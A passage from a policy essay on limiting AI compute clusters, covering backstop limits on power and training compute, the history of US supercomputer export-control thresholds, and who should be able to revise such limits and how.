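However, a ratio does not limit size, and it falls whenever devices get faster. The fast cluster can do the same training run as the H100 cluster in the same time, but its ratio makes it look a hundred times less suited to training. A ratio is therefore useful for traffic leaving a pod only if the rule also caps the pod's total throughput.

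### Backstops

A backstop is a second limit that still works if the ratings used for the main limit are wrong. It could cap the power a site draws or the total compute of a training run.

An electricity company can measure a cluster's power use without trusting the chip maker. A drafter might therefore add a limit of 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s draw, to the throughput cap. The H100 cluster would exceed this limit. The fast cluster would stay far below it if each device used as much power as an H100. The low-precision cluster would also stay far below it, drawing between 0.8 and 1.6 megawatts at the T100's planned consumption. The power limit would miss both clusters for the same reason as the device cap.

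American officials once considered a power-based measure for supercomputers. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, describes how an advisory committee rejected it. Two equally fast computers could get different scores because they had different boxes, power supplies and disk drives. Power is more useful for checking declarations. If a site draws far more power than its declared devices should need, inspectors have reason to look for undeclared ones.

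A limit on training compute applies directly to the run that the cluster cap is meant to prevent, so it would still prohibit a 10²⁶ FLOP run on the fast cluster if the cap didn't cover that cluster. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) add in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, that developers can estimate training compute in advance and that cloud providers could potentially check it without seeing proprietary information.

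The weakness of training-compute thresholds is that regulators depend on developers' reports and on a definition of training. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, points out that there is no agreed standard for what to count. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, in which a model learns from a large body of general data. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Erben and colleagues warn that pre-training compute has become a poorer guide to a model's ability, partly because newer models do more computation when answering a question. The law article recommends using a compute threshold to identify models for closer scrutiny, and setting a procedure for updating it.

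The limits on cluster size and training compute compensate for each other's weaknesses. Inspectors can see a cluster before anyone starts a training run on it, and if they misjudge the hardware, a run that exceeds the compute limit is still illegal.

### How the United States revised its supercomputer limit

American controls on supercomputer exports provide the longest record of revising a limit on computing speed. Until 2006 the limit used the composite theoretical performance (CTP) rating, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1992, any computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export licence (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress). From 1996 the limit depended on the destination. The table gives the limits for countries such as China and Russia. Until August 2000, a lower limit applied to military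 buyers there.

| Date of change | Limit above which an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| Early 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraFLOPS |
| March 2023 | 70 weighted teraFLOPS, up from 29 |

The limit rose 27-fold from 1996 to 2002. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1996 limit would have covered many office machines.

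Officials set the new limits by forecasting which computers would soon be common. In August 2000, they expected eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001, so they set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS. The law also required the President to tell Congress about all the potential military uses of the newly permitted computers. GAO found that the August report covered 22 military applications, while an earlier government study had listed 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Forty-seven of the 172 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the change had just freed from licensing.

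The criticism had little effect on later changes. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the January 2001 increase was also inadequately justified. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reported that the justification for the increase to 190,000 MTOPS again focused on how widely available such computers were.

GAO's more basic objection in 2000 was that the limit applied to individual machines. Buyers could use readily available parts to link uncontrolled computers into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory said that people in China and India had the necessary skills, although running such a cluster was harder than building one. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

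#### The CTP formula

The 2006 rule in the Federal Register sets out how officials calculated CTP. They first worked out how many operations per second each processor could do. They then multiplied this rate by a factor for word length, the number of bits in each number:

factor = 1/3 + word length ÷ 96

A 64-bit operation counted in full, a 16-bit operation as half and a 4-bit operation as three-eighths. To rate a machine with several processors, officials added up their scores, fastest first, with a discount on every processor after the first:

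CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

TP is the score of one processor, and C is the fraction of that score that counted toward the total. For processors that shared memory, C was 0.75. For processors joined by data channels, C started at 0.75 and fell to 0.60 after the 32nd processor, 0.45 after the 64th and 0.30 after the 256th. It usually fell further if a processor's channels carried less than 20 megabytes per second. A machine with 100 identical processors on fast channels therefore counted as about 60 processors.

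CTP combined throughput and interconnect in one measure, but its constants went out of date. By 2006, the same regulations controlled equipment for linking computers only if it carried more than 1,250 megabytes per second. Processors linked at such speeds were all far above the threshold of 20 megabytes per second, so the formula could not distinguish good networks from excellent ones.

#### The formula that replaced it

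A study for the Departments of Commerce and Defense concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls, but replacing it took more than ten years. According to the Federal Register, people had proposed alternatives since 1999, including simply counting processors and adding memory or interconnect bandwidth to the formula. Officials found that every proposal raised problems of definition or needed more confidential data from manufacturers.

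They settled on adjusted peak performance (APP), which is simpler:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, counting only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. It is multiplied by a weight, W, which is 0.9 for vector processors, which handle long lists of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The limit of 0.75 weighted teraFLOPS therefore allowed about 0.83 trillion operations per second on vector processors and 2.5 trillion on others.

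The new formula exempted clusters by not adding up processors joined by a local network. Officials set the limit partly in recognition of the clusters that China had already built from ordinary parts. They could exempt clusters because they were mainly concerned about specially built machines. A limit on AI clusters could not copy the exemption, because it is meant to control large numbers of networked commercial chips.

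APP would also have failed for AI hardware because a device without 64-bit arithmetic scores zero, however fast it is at 4 or 16 bits. CTP counted a 4-bit operation as three-quarters of a 16-bit one, and TPP now counts it as a quarter. Each formula reflects the workloads it was designed for, so a regulator who reuses one should check that it suits the workloads the new limit covers.

Officials also had to convert every old threshold to the new unit. For many of them, they found a chip whose CTP matched the old threshold, calculated its APP and rounded up. The results were inconsistent. A threshold of 28,000 MTOPS in one provision became 0.002 weighted teraFLOPS, while a lower threshold of 12,000 MTOPS in another became 0.003.

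Officials raised the main limit several times but also forgot to update the exemption from notifying Congress, which applied to controlled computers of up to 500 MTOPS. By 2006, no controlled computer was that slow.

### Who should be able to change the limit

A legislature can fix the threshold in a statute, which makes it predictable and hard for lobbyists to change quietly, but also slow to update. A law passed in 1997 required the President to justify each increase in the supercomputer threshold to Congress and then wait, at first for six months and later for 60 days. In January 2001, President Clinton said he supported ending the controls because there was no meaningful standard for them, but he kept them because the law required it. In 2003, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the requirements.

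The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) still described a duty to report changes in "composite theoretical performance", a measure the bureau had stopped using for computers in 2006. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries that coordinate their export controls. In December 2021, its members agreed to raise the limit for computers from 29 to 70 weighted teraFLOPS, because ordinary business servers with 32 processors were about to exceed the old limit. They expected the new one to last a few years. The American change took effect 15 months later. An earlier increase, agreed at the group's 2015 meeting, entered American law in September 2016, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016).

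Automatic indexing would avoid these delays. GAO describes a proposal from Sandia National Laboratories to set the limit at a multiple of the speed of a mass-produced processor, updated about every six months. Critics doubted that the sales data would be reliable, and a government official objected that the index had nothing to do with national security. Another proposal would have required licences only for machines fast enough to join the public list of the world's 500 fastest computers. Supporters liked that anyone could check the list, and that one or two new chips would not suddenly move the limit.

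Indexing a limit on AI clusters makes sense only if the index serves the limit's purpose. If the cap of 10,000 H100-equivalents rose with device speed, at Epoch AI's rate of 1.41-fold a year, it would pass 29,300 H100-equivalents in a little over three years and allow the training run it was meant to prevent. If the cap instead fell as algorithms improved, which cuts the compute needed for a given ability about threefold a year, it would drop to 370 H100-equivalents in three years.

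The choice between these two indexes depends on the aim of the limit, so a drafter has to settle the aim first. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and such a threshold should rise as the leading developers use more compute. MIRI wants to stop anyone from reaching a particular level of AI ability, so its limit would have to stay the same or fall.

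The third option is to let a technical body change the limit. Under the EU's AI Act, the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold should be updated as technology develops. Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. They say their advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would give its technical body more power, letting the body's head change the permitted cluster size immediately if waiting would create a security risk. After thirty days, the change needs the approval of the governing council, initially the United States and China, and either can veto it. If a company unexpectedly began selling a device equal to fifty H100s, the head could act the same day.

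The thirty-day limit protects countries from an overreaching official, but a lasting change needs the agreement of two rivals. If one of them led the world in photonic chips, it would have a reason to veto a stricter limit. The emergency power also covers only compute thresholds, cluster size and the boundaries of banned research. Read literally, it would let the head halve the cluster limit overnight but not change the definition of an AI chip, which may leave out some photonic devices. The head would have to propose that change in the ordinary way.

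Combining the options could work better than any of them alone. The legislature would state the purpose and the starting limit, and the technical body could rate new devices and tighten the limit temporarily. Only the legislature, or its equivalent in a treaty, could loosen it. Every change in the supercomputer table from 1996 to 2002 loosened the limits, and officials justified the changes mainly by what was already on sale. However, a body that can only tighten may keep harmless products off the market until the legislature finds time to act. Scheduled reviews, at least yearly while devices are changing quickly, would reduce that problem.

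### Signs that a limit has gone stale

The supercomputer record contains some warning signs. According to the 2006 Federal Register rule, the new limit would cut licence applications for supercomputers by about 90%, or six applications in six months, which implies only about seven under the old limit. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that in January 2002 officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers, some of them for machines no longer advanced enough to need a licence.

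Other signs follow from the weaknesses of each unit.

| Sign | Who should look for it | Data they need |
|---|---|---|
| The largest legal cluster could finish the forbidden run in the time the drafters assumed | Technical body, at every review | Ratings of the newest devices, utilisation in recent large runs, longest recent training times |
| One device on sale reaches a tenth of the cluster limit | Technical body, at every major product launch | Throughput at each precision, memory, expected sales |
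| A device's highest rating is several times its 16-bit rating | Independent testing laboratory | Speed and accuracy measured in the same test |
| Makers release products just below a threshold | Export control officials | Data sheets, customs and sales records |
| Developers train large models over slow links or on several separate sites | Technical body and intelligence services | Published training reports, bandwidth between sites, records from cloud providers |
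| Models trained with less compute match the abilities the limit was meant to prevent | Government institutes that test AI models | Test scores alongside training compute |
| Applications dry up while hardware sales grow, or inspectors spend their time on obsolete machines | Licensing office | Applications, sales and inspection results for each year |
| Related rules contain thresholds that no longer match | Legal staff, whenever any number changes | A list of every provision that uses the unit |

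Someone outside the body that sets the limit should also check for these signs. When GAO recommended an expert review of the computer controls in 2000, the Departments of Commerce and Defense replied that they were already studying the question, but neither provided evidence of the study when GAO asked for it. An outside auditor needs a legal right to the data in the table, including confidential device ratings, and should report to the legislature or treaty council that can change the limit.
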